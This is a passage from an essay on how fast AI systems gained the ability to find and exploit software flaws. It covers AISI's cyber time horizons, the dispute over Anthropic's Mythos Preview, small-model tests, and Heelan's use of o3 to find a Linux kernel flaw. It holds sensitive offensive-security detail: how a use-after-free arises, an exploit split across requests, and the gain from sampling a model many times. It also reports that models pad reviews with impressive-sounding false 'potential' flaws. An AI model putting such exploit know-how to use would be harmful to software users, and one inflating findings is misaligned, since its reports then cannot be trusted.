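GPT-5 scored 79% on XBOW's benchmark in August 2025 but found only 60% of the flaws in the newer test, so the two tests must differ and their results shouldn't be read as one series. Within the newer test, the number of missed flaws fell by three quarters in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Ziegler found that GPT-5.5 did better without a program's source code than GPT-5 did with it. XBOW had early access to GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, which is another reason to want an independent test.

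Newer models also seem to need less guidance and to do some of the work that once went into a scaffold. In 2024 Google's researchers sorted through SQLite's commits to give Big Sleep somewhere to start. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 had used standard tools, such as debuggers and fuzzers, to find more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software without specific instructions. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos could find more with a weaker prompt than earlier models could.

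### AISI's cyber time horizon

The UK's AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. Models succeed less often at longer tasks, and a model's time horizon at 80% reliability is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimated this horizon at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the model itself may take much more or much less time than that to complete such a task.

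The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Every model gets the same simple scaffold and may use at most 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. AISI's series is one of the few that keep the scaffold and token budget fixed while the model changes.

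In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about 5.9-fold a year.

| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in a year | A 16-minute horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 45 minutes |
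| 4.7 months | 2.55 | 5.9 times | 94 minutes |

Over two years, the slower rate would produce 8-fold growth and the faster rate about 34-fold growth.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether this was a single jump or the start of faster growth, and it can no longer find out from its tasks. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so the tasks can't measure either model's true horizon.

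The rates are also uncertain because AISI fitted the curve to only a few models, though leaving out any one of them moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The token limit also holds back newer models more than older ones, because newer models make better use of a large budget. The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but an attacker who paid for more tokens could get more out of a recent model than AISI's horizon suggests.

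Results from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons on software engineering tasks, show similar growth. AISI calculated from them that the software horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Time horizons on two separate sets of tasks therefore grew roughly sixfold or sevenfold a year, although both sets mostly test the same companies' models.

### A steady trend, a jump or publicity?

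Meserole told Congress that the newest models "do not represent an unexpected jump in capability". He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. His main evidence was an early 2025 forecast by four AI security researchers that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing ordinary software bugs, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. Three leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos.

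The forecast was good, but it was about programming, and skill at SWE-bench doesn't always carry over to security. Wang and colleagues tried three models that other researchers had trained for SWE-bench-style tasks, and none scored above 2% on CyberGym. Those models were small, and the two skills may well be more closely related in large general models. Meserole's other evidence was his list of finds, which has the same problems as any list of firsts.

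Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. The model's performance in April 2026 matched what would have been expected from the trend in November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw, so the jump Epoch AI found was mainly in writing exploits. It knew of no benchmark of finding flaws in source code that the best models hadn't already saturated. The closest was an internal Anthropic test in which a model has to find a flaw in open-source code and then exploit it as far as it can. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 76.7% of cases, a modest improvement on the 61.5% for Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already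 very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it made fewer false reports and judged severity better.

A steady trend in programming and a jump in exploit writing can both be real. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI likewise called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. It later wrote that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing.

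Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (2026) quotes the security expert as calling the launch of Mythos Preview "very much a PR play by Anthropic". In the same post, Schneier described AI systems as already superhuman at finding and exploiting flaws, but he objected to reporters treating one company's model as the turning point. A month later, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) pointed out that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that anyone could use GPT-5.5.

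XBOW (2026) offers some support for this, having tested both models and found GPT-5.5 more efficient at discovering flaws. But many of the early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, the version that Glasswing partners received was clearly better on the harder exploit benchmarks. On AISI's simulated company network, GPT-5.5 and the preliminary Mythos each completed the attack in three of ten attempts, while the newer Mythos completed it in six. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be luck. AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, provides stronger evidence, because the newer Mythos completed it three times and no other model had completed it.

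Anthropic had a commercial reason to make the launch dramatic, but the model was also better than rival models at exploiting flaws. For finding flaws, the public evidence doesn't show whether the results came from a better model or from much higher spending.

### Could small models have found the same flaws?

The strongest challenge to the importance of new models came from AISLE, the company that had found twelve flaws in OpenSSL. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took the code containing flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview and gave it to small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download. All eight models he tried recognised the 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, including the smallest, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. He concluded that a company's advantage lies in the system around the model.

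Fort had removed most of the difficulty of finding a flaw in a large program. He gave the models only the function that contained the flaw, so they didn't have to search FreeBSD for it. He also told them that the function handled data from the network and that a particular length came from the incoming message, so the sender controlled it. Fort acknowledged that these weren't tests of finding flaws from scratch, but argued that a good scaffold would isolate the code in the same way.

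After Fort published the results, a reader pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the function. Fort then tested six models three times each on both versions.

| Model | Reported a flaw in the faulty code | Reported a flaw in the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
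| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The last three models' success on the faulty code is not evidence that they can detect the flaw, because they would have reported one either way. Together, the six models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of 18 on the repaired code, so a report was only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was there. If the odds that a function has a flaw start at 1 to 5,000, such a report raises them to about 1 to 3,300. The repaired function is an unusually hard case because it looks so much like the faulty one, and the models might report fewer false flaws in ordinary code. Still, someone who used them to search a whole operating system would need a very good way to discard false reports. Fort drew the same conclusion and took it as further evidence that the system is important.

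The small models did worse on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's network code. Only one of eight, GPT-OSS-120b, explained it fully, and Qwen3 classified the code as robust. Larger models weren't always better, though. Fort also tested over 25 models on a short program that looks vulnerable but discards the user's input. Several small models detected this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most versions of GPT-5.4 did not.

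Semgrep, which also sells tools for checking code, reports in *Needles and haystacks* that models did better with more help. Given the whole file, no model correctly found a flaw that Mythos had discovered. Given only the faulty function, the models came closer, but none found the flaw reliably. They were reliable only when given a precise description of how the flaw worked. Semgrep thinks AISLE's prompts amounted to such a description, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the dispute, also objects to the hints. The FreeBSD prompt seems to have given more help than the function alone but less than a precise description.

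AISLE answered part of this criticism with a simple scanner that runs small models over a whole codebase. *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw without anyone telling it where to look, and found new bugs that FreeBSD's developers confirmed. This is much better evidence than the original test. AISLE stresses that the small models cost far less per token, but the cost per confirmed flaw, including the time people spend on false reports, would be more informative.

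None of this tested whether small models could build the attack. Mythos Preview's exploit for FreeBSD needed over 1,000 bytes, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 304 at a time, so the model split the attack across 15 requests. When Fort described the problem to the small models, none proposed this solution. Several proposed other solutions that looked plausible, but nobody tried them.

AISI has compared open and closed models more directly. It found that GLM-5.2, the best open model it had tested when the model was released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Open models were therefore about four months behind on such tasks, which gives defenders little time to fix their software first. But Opus 4.6 was the model before Mythos Preview, so this result doesn't support the idea that open models could already do everything Mythos did.

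### Did the cases of 2024 and 2025 give fair warning?

The developers of these systems were often cautious at the time. Google's researchers played down the practical value of both Naptime and Big Sleep in 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5 didn't reach its threshold for high cyber risk. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, recalls that the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, discussed AI cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms in 2025 and covered real incidents in 2026.

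Others expected rapid progress. De Moor and Ziegler of XBOW, which had a commercial interest in the claim, wrote in August 2025 that improvement in AI hacking was accelerating dramatically. The SWE-bench forecast shows that extending a trend could work well for programming, but the same method would have underestimated progress in hacking. In November 2025, AISI's doubling time of eight months implied that the horizon would grow about 1.5 times by April 2026. The later estimate of 4.7 months implied that it would double. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both projections, although AISI had never offered its curve as a prediction.

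*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy research institute IAPS, argues that models had shown sophisticated cyber capabilities throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was already a notable jump. That seems right for finding flaws. By the end of 2025, the AI Cyber Challenge, XBOW's reports and the fixes in curl had all provided evidence of this ability, each with outside confirmation. There was much less warning about exploits. Most of the public cases didn't include them, and as late as March 2026 Anthropic's best released model nearly always failed to write one for Firefox's engine. The public record gave reason to expect that AI would find far more flaws in 2026, but little reason to expect that it would start exploiting them so reliably within weeks.

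## Why did people who use chatbots not see it?

By the end of 2025, people who followed security news had good reason to think that AI could find real flaws in software. Several writers argued that most AI users had not noticed this, because the progress came in work they did not try and could not judge.

### The claim that progress became invisible

The journalist Garrison Lovely made this argument early, though about AI in general. In his TIME essay *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, Lovely (2025) wrote that progress hadn't stalled but had "become invisible to most people". He was responding to reports from late 2024 that bigger models no longer brought proportional gains, and to a widespread feeling that chatbots had barely improved since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

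Lovely cited test results as evidence. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions, and by September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had outscored human experts in the same fields. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair software bugs, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Most people weren't doing graduate-level science, so they couldn't notice these gains. They still saw chatbots invent facts and miscount the letters in "strawberry". Lovely feared that politicians and the public would judge AI by those mistakes and be unprepared for what came next.

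Lovely had recently changed his own mind. In a companion post on Obsolete, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, he recalled writing in June 2024 that AI had improved only marginally since GPT-4, and said he now thought this was wrong. TIME later removed one piece of his evidence, a paper that MIT had retracted, but the test scores didn't depend on it. Lovely didn't discuss software flaws.

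Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team, argued in April 2026 that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT the year before and let it settle their opinion. He added that even people who paid $200 a month for the best models might not see much difference, because the models had improved most in technical fields such as programming, mathematics and research, and much less at typical requests for advice or help with writing. In the passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Karpathy wrote that ChatGPT's voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" while OpenAI's best paid programming agent could work on its own for an hour. He said the best agents could also find and exploit vulnerabilities. He thought the people who had seen only the voice mode and the people who used the agents at work were talking past each other.

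Lovely and Karpathy had good evidence of what the models could do, but much less evidence of what the public believed. To gauge public belief, Lovely relied on newspaper headlines and Karpathy relied on posts in his social media feed.

### Where the gains came and what people ask for

Karpathy gave two reasons why progress was so uneven. Businesses pay more for programming than for small talk, and programming is better suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can reliably check the result, which is possible for an input meant to crash the parcel locker but not for a letter of condolence.

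Searching for flaws suits this kind of training unusually well. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher whose comment Willison (2026) reposted in February, thought it might be the software task best suited to language models. Flaws follow patterns, and a model can learn from the huge public record of old ones and from the results of tests it runs. He said the researchers he talked to were taking this seriously.

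Few chatbot users ever ask for anything like this, and many seem to ask for little that is difficult. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* found that among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of what OpenAI calls "thinking capabilities" as the median user. Heavy users also requested almost three times as much per message, so they weren't simply sending more messages. Writing for OpenAI, Osborne (2026) warned in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that countries could fall behind if this gap continued to grow.

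The heaviest users of almost any product use it several times as much as the typical user, so the sevenfold gap is less striking than it sounds. The figure also excludes everyone on the free plan. heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objected that OpenAI treated the number of reasoning tokens people used as a sign of how productive they were, and that OpenAI itself would gain most if people used more. High token use may also come from something like planning a holiday rather than from work.

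OpenAI measured how people used ChatGPT, not what they thought AI could do, so its figures don't directly test Lovely's claim. A direct test would ask casual users, programmers and security specialists whether AI could, for example, find an unknown flaw in a web browser, and compare their answers with evaluation results from the same month.

### What a chat window left out

Even a user who asked about security would often have got a poor answer from a capable model. In Google's Naptime tests, GPT-4 Turbo did far better with tools than when it could only write answers. An ordinary chat window in 2024 offered few such tools, so the user would have had to find the relevant code, paste it in, run the suggested input and report the result.

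Chatbots also had habits that made them worse at this work. Valentine (2025) described these habits in *On Recent AI Model Progress*. He had co-founded ZeroPath, one of the companies whose tools curl's developers later used. His customers had far more security alerts than they could handle and wanted to hear only about problems in software that was actually running, preferably where an attacker could reach it over the internet. When he told the models this, they complied only some of the time. They tended to respond as though a developer had pasted the code into ChatGPT and asked for comments, listing "potential" problems that nobody could exploit. Valentine suspected that training had taught them to sound clever in conversation, and that pointing out a possible problem sounds cleverer than saying the code is fine.

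This is a minor nuisance in a chat, but it produces thousands of false reports in a system that scans thousands of files. Another developer of such tools described a remedy in the discussion under the version of Valentine's post titled *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*. Each report had to name a line of code and supply an input, and a separate program then ran the input and recorded whether execution reached that line. This doesn't prove there is a flaw, but a model can't pass the check just by sounding convincing.

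By 2026, much of this extra machinery was available ready-made. Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that finding flaws had once needed elaborate scaffolding, but that someone could now ask a programming agent such as Claude Code or Codex to find a crash and more or less expect it to succeed. People who knew AI only through a chat window still had none of this machinery.

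### Sean Heelan's experiment with o3

An experiment from May 2025 came unusually close to what a chatbot user could have done. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan sent code and instructions to OpenAI's o3 and read the replies, without tools, an agent or a scaffold. He used the API, which lets programs send requests to a model, but o3 was also available in ChatGPT.

Heelan, a security researcher, had been examining ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had found a use-after-free flaw by hand. In this kind of flaw, a program gives up a piece of memory but goes on using it. Suppose the parcel locker keeps a note of who is logged in. When that person logs in again, the program deletes the note so that it can write a new one. If the second login fails halfway, the program never writes the new note but still reads the same piece of memory, which may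 by then hold something else, such as text that an attacker typed.

The flaw in ksmbd was much like this. It arose when a user who was already logged in tried to authenticate again with Kerberos, a common login system. Heelan thought it made a good test because it was neither trivial nor extremely hard. He could have explained it to a colleague in ten minutes.

He gave o3 the code that handles a login request and the functions it calls, up to three levels deep. With the code for receiving requests and closing connections, this came to about 3,300 lines. He told the model to look for use-after-free flaws, explained what ksmbd does and who might attack it, and urged it to report nothing rather than something false. He had no idea whether this last instruction helped, and compared writing his prompt to saying a prayer.

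Heelan tried to choose the code by a rule that an automatic tool could follow. But he stopped at three levels because he knew that was enough to include the flaw, and someone searching for an unknown flaw wouldn't know that. Telling the model which kind of flaw to look for must also have helped.

Heelan ran the same request 100 times. o3 found the flaw in eight runs, concluded that there was no bug in 66, and produced 28 false reports. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because one or two runs produced more than one report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in three of 100 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Heelan described o3's result as a twofold to threefold improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though with so few hits the difference could be partly luck.

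Next, Heelan gave o3 the code for every kind of request at once, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. It found the Kerberos flaw in only one of those runs. But while reading the other reports, he came across a flaw he hadn't known about.

This flaw was in ksmbd's code for logging off. Two connections can share one login session. When a user logs off on one connection, ksmbd waits for that connection's requests to finish and then discards the user's record, without waiting for the other connection, which may still be reading it. According to o3's report, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's memory and perhaps run code there, or at least to crash the machine. The flaw's identifier is CVE-2025-37899, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-37899*, an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, links to the Linux developers' fixes. Heelan didn't describe a working exploit,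 so this counts as a confirmed flaw on the ladder of evidence.

### What an 8% success rate means

Someone who ran Heelan's first experiment once would most likely have been told that the code was fine. When o3 did report a flaw, the report was wrong in 28 of 36 cases. That person could reasonably have concluded that the model was no use for finding flaws.

Repeating the request makes finding the flaw much more likely. If each run has an 8% chance of finding it, each has a 92% chance of missing it, and the chance that 100 runs all miss it is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The table gives the chance of finding the flaw at least once at each success rate Heelan observed.

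| Model and code | Hits in 100 runs | Chance of a hit in 1 run | In 10 runs | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8 | 8% | 57% | 99.98% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3,300 lines | 3 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The true success rates could be somewhat higher or lower, since Heelan estimated each from only 100 runs. This hardly matters for o3 on the shorter code, because even if the true rate were 4%, 100 runs would include at least one hit about 98% of the time. It matters more on the longer code, where there was only one hit and another 100 runs could easily have produced none.

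The calculation also works only when the model has some chance of success. If it can't follow the reasoning at all, more runs won't help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed in all 100 runs, as such a model would be expected to, but a model with a 1% chance per run would also miss every time in more than a third of 100-run experiments.

A correct report is of little use until someone recognises it. Someone has to check the reports, because the most common answer was that there was no bug, and choosing that answer would miss the flaw. If each check takes half an hour, the 36 reports from the first experiment would take 18 hours, although a person who read them in random order would reach a correct one after about four reports, or two hours.

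That is cheap, but it assumes the person already knows which code to examine. Suppose they ran o3 100 times on each of ten pieces of code, only one of which had a flaw, and got 28 false reports from each. They would have 288 reports, eight of them correct. At half an hour per report, checking them all would take 144 hours. Heelan put the ratio of real to false reports in his case at about 1 to 50. Checking one real report and 50 false ones at the same rate would take more than three working days.

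A validator could do much of this checking, but the logoff flaw shows up only when two connections happen to act in the wrong order, so a test might miss it. A chat user without a validator has more to read with every extra attempt, while an attacker or security company with automated checks can make a hundred attempts with little more effort than one.

### The expertise needed to read an answer

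Checking a report can take more skill than the half-hour suggests. When Heelan reported the Kerberos flaw, he proposed a fix that marked the user's record as gone once the program had discarded it. After reading o3's report on the logoff flaw, he realised this wasn't enough. The logoff code already did this, but it was still vulnerable because another connection could use the record after it was discarded and before it was marked as gone.

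Heelan had exploited this same property of ksmbd to reach an earlier flaw but still hadn't thought of it. When he reread o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw, he found that some contained the same mistake as his fix and others described the problem. He concluded that he would in theory have written a better fix with o3's help, but with so many false reports, he wasn't sure he would have read each one carefully enough to notice the problem.

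If an expert on this code could overlook the point, someone who doesn't program could not have told the eight correct reports from the 28 false ones, because they all used the same vocabulary and were about the same functions. A user can see at once that a chatbot has miscounted the letters in a word, but can't tell whether it has correctly explained what happens when two connections share a session. The tasks people could judge for themselves therefore made the models look worse than they were.

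### Older models and private results

Many people were also judging models that were well behind the best. Willison thought it wasn't obvious to most users that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. In April 2026, it gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. People might expect the version they can speak with to be the smartest.

Heelan's results suggest that the choice of model could matter a lot for finding flaws, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in all 100 runs and o3 succeeded in some. The gap was wider in the 2024 experiments at the University of Illinois, where GPT-4 exploited most of the flaws and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original free ChatGPT, exploited none.

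In 2026 the public couldn't buy Mythos Preview at all, and companies also had their public models refuse some security requests.

Because of coordinated disclosure, the public often hears how many flaws a system found long before it can examine the evidence, as with Big Sleep's first 20 flaws and most of Mythos Preview's. Readers who had heard many inflated claims about AI had little basis for telling these announcements apart from those claims.

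Specialists couldn't see it clearly either. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* calls their view of AI's cyber capabilities "remarkably murky". The companies that use AI to find flaws publish only part of what they know, and commercial interests influence which part. Victims keep most attacks private, and investigators often don't look closely enough to tell whether AI was involved. AI companies have the clearest evidence in their records of how people use their models, and they share it when it suits them. Those records also don't cover attackers who download an open model and run it themselves.

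### Specialists who were unimpressed

Some people who attempted such tasks every day also saw little progress, and Valentine is the best example. His company had been searching code for flaws since June 2024, and he wrote in March 2025 that hardly any new model had helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been a clear improvement in the company's first months. The next two versions brought a small gain and then a smaller one, and nothing else he had tried, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, made a significant difference. His scanner had improved a lot, but he credited ordinary engineering for that. Other founders of AI companies told him much the same about their own fields.

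He considered several explanations. AI companies might be training their models on the test answers, or the tests might consist of short puzzles that were little like long, messy work. Or the models might be capable enough but too prone to giving impressive-sounding answers.

Some of the result may have come from how Valentine's company measured progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun to saturate the company's early benchmark, which would have left later models little room to improve. But Valentine said the new models hadn't helped his developers find new bugs either. In the same discussion, the developer who checked lines of code reported a similar experience, though his team hadn't yet worked out whether OpenAI's reasoning models lacked the ability or needed different instructions. Later that year, GPT-5 did much better in XBOW's system than in OpenAI's own tests, which suggests that instructions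 and tools could matter a great deal.

Valentine also gave the models a harder task than Heelan did. The models had to search a codebase too large to read at once and work out what the software was supposed to protect, whereas Heelan chose the code and explained the threat himself. Two months after Valentine's post, Heelan wrote that with o3 the results on real problems had finally lived up to the hope, so the accounts may differ because the models had improved as well as because the tasks were different.

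Valentine seems to have changed his mind later. Someone asked under his post whether his experience was different since the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Someone who was apparently Valentine replied that it was completely different, and that the flaws the company was finding with OpenAI's latest programming models were crazy.

Some criminals were sceptical too, although they had an obvious motive to notice. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes a study by Dupont and colleagues of conversations on underground forums between January and July 2025, in which criminals argued over which models to use and generally doubted that AI was much help in attacks. People on such forums are often badly informed, and the most capable attackers rarely post there. Still, many would-be hackers did not see what AI could do, so it is hard to blame casual chatbot users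 for not seeing it.

Others knew about the finds and thought people were making too much of them. Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that language models had been finding flaws for years, so Mythos Preview's ability wasn't new. He pointed to its CyberGym score, about 16 points higher than Opus 4.6's, and called this solid but incremental progress.

Newport was misled by a public benchmark score, not by a free chatbot. He was right that the ability wasn't new, but the score is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. The failure rate on CyberGym fell from 33.4% for Opus 4.6 to 16.9% for Mythos Preview, or by about half. If Opus 4.6's later score of 74% is the better one, the failure rate fell by about a third. More importantly, CyberGym doesn't test exploit writing, where Epoch AI found Mythos Preview's main advance.

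### How much there was to see

People could learn from the news that AI was finding software flaws, even if they couldn't learn it by using a chatbot. Companies announced the cases and journalists covered them. XBOW's leaderboard position and the result of the AI Cyber Challenge were in the news in the summer of 2025. Linuxiac's *ChatGPT’s o3 Model Found Remote Zeroday in Linux Kernel Code* named a product that millions of people had heard of. By August 2026, Lovely was writing in TIME about the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

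Chatbot users who heard about these results may not have believed them. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, pointed out that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate, which makes it easy to ignore a steady stream of slightly better test scores. It found accounts from open-source maintainers more persuasive. Many of them said the security reports they received had become much better, and they probably had no financial reason to praise the tools. But most of this evidence came in 2026. A year earlier, curl's maintainers were complaining about AI slop, so anyone who listened to them had good reason to think poorly of AI-generated security reports.

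People who used AI for programming did notice a change. Willison (2026) wrote in January that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an "inflection point", after which many harder programming problems came within reach. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, agreed that November 2025 was an important moment, and his page includes the account of a programmer who stopped writing code by hand around then, after almost four decades. Unlike a chatbot in a chat window, programmers' agents could read a whole project, run it and try again after an error, and the programmers could judge the results. They saw the improvement in ordinary software work, which uses many of the skills that help an agent find flaws.

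Casual users with a low opinion of chatbots were also right not to trust a single answer about the security of their software. Someone who asked o3 once about Heelan's code had an 8% chance of getting the right answer, and no way to recognise it if it came. But they would have been wrong to assume that a security company or an attacker, who could ask a hundred times and check every answer, would do no better.
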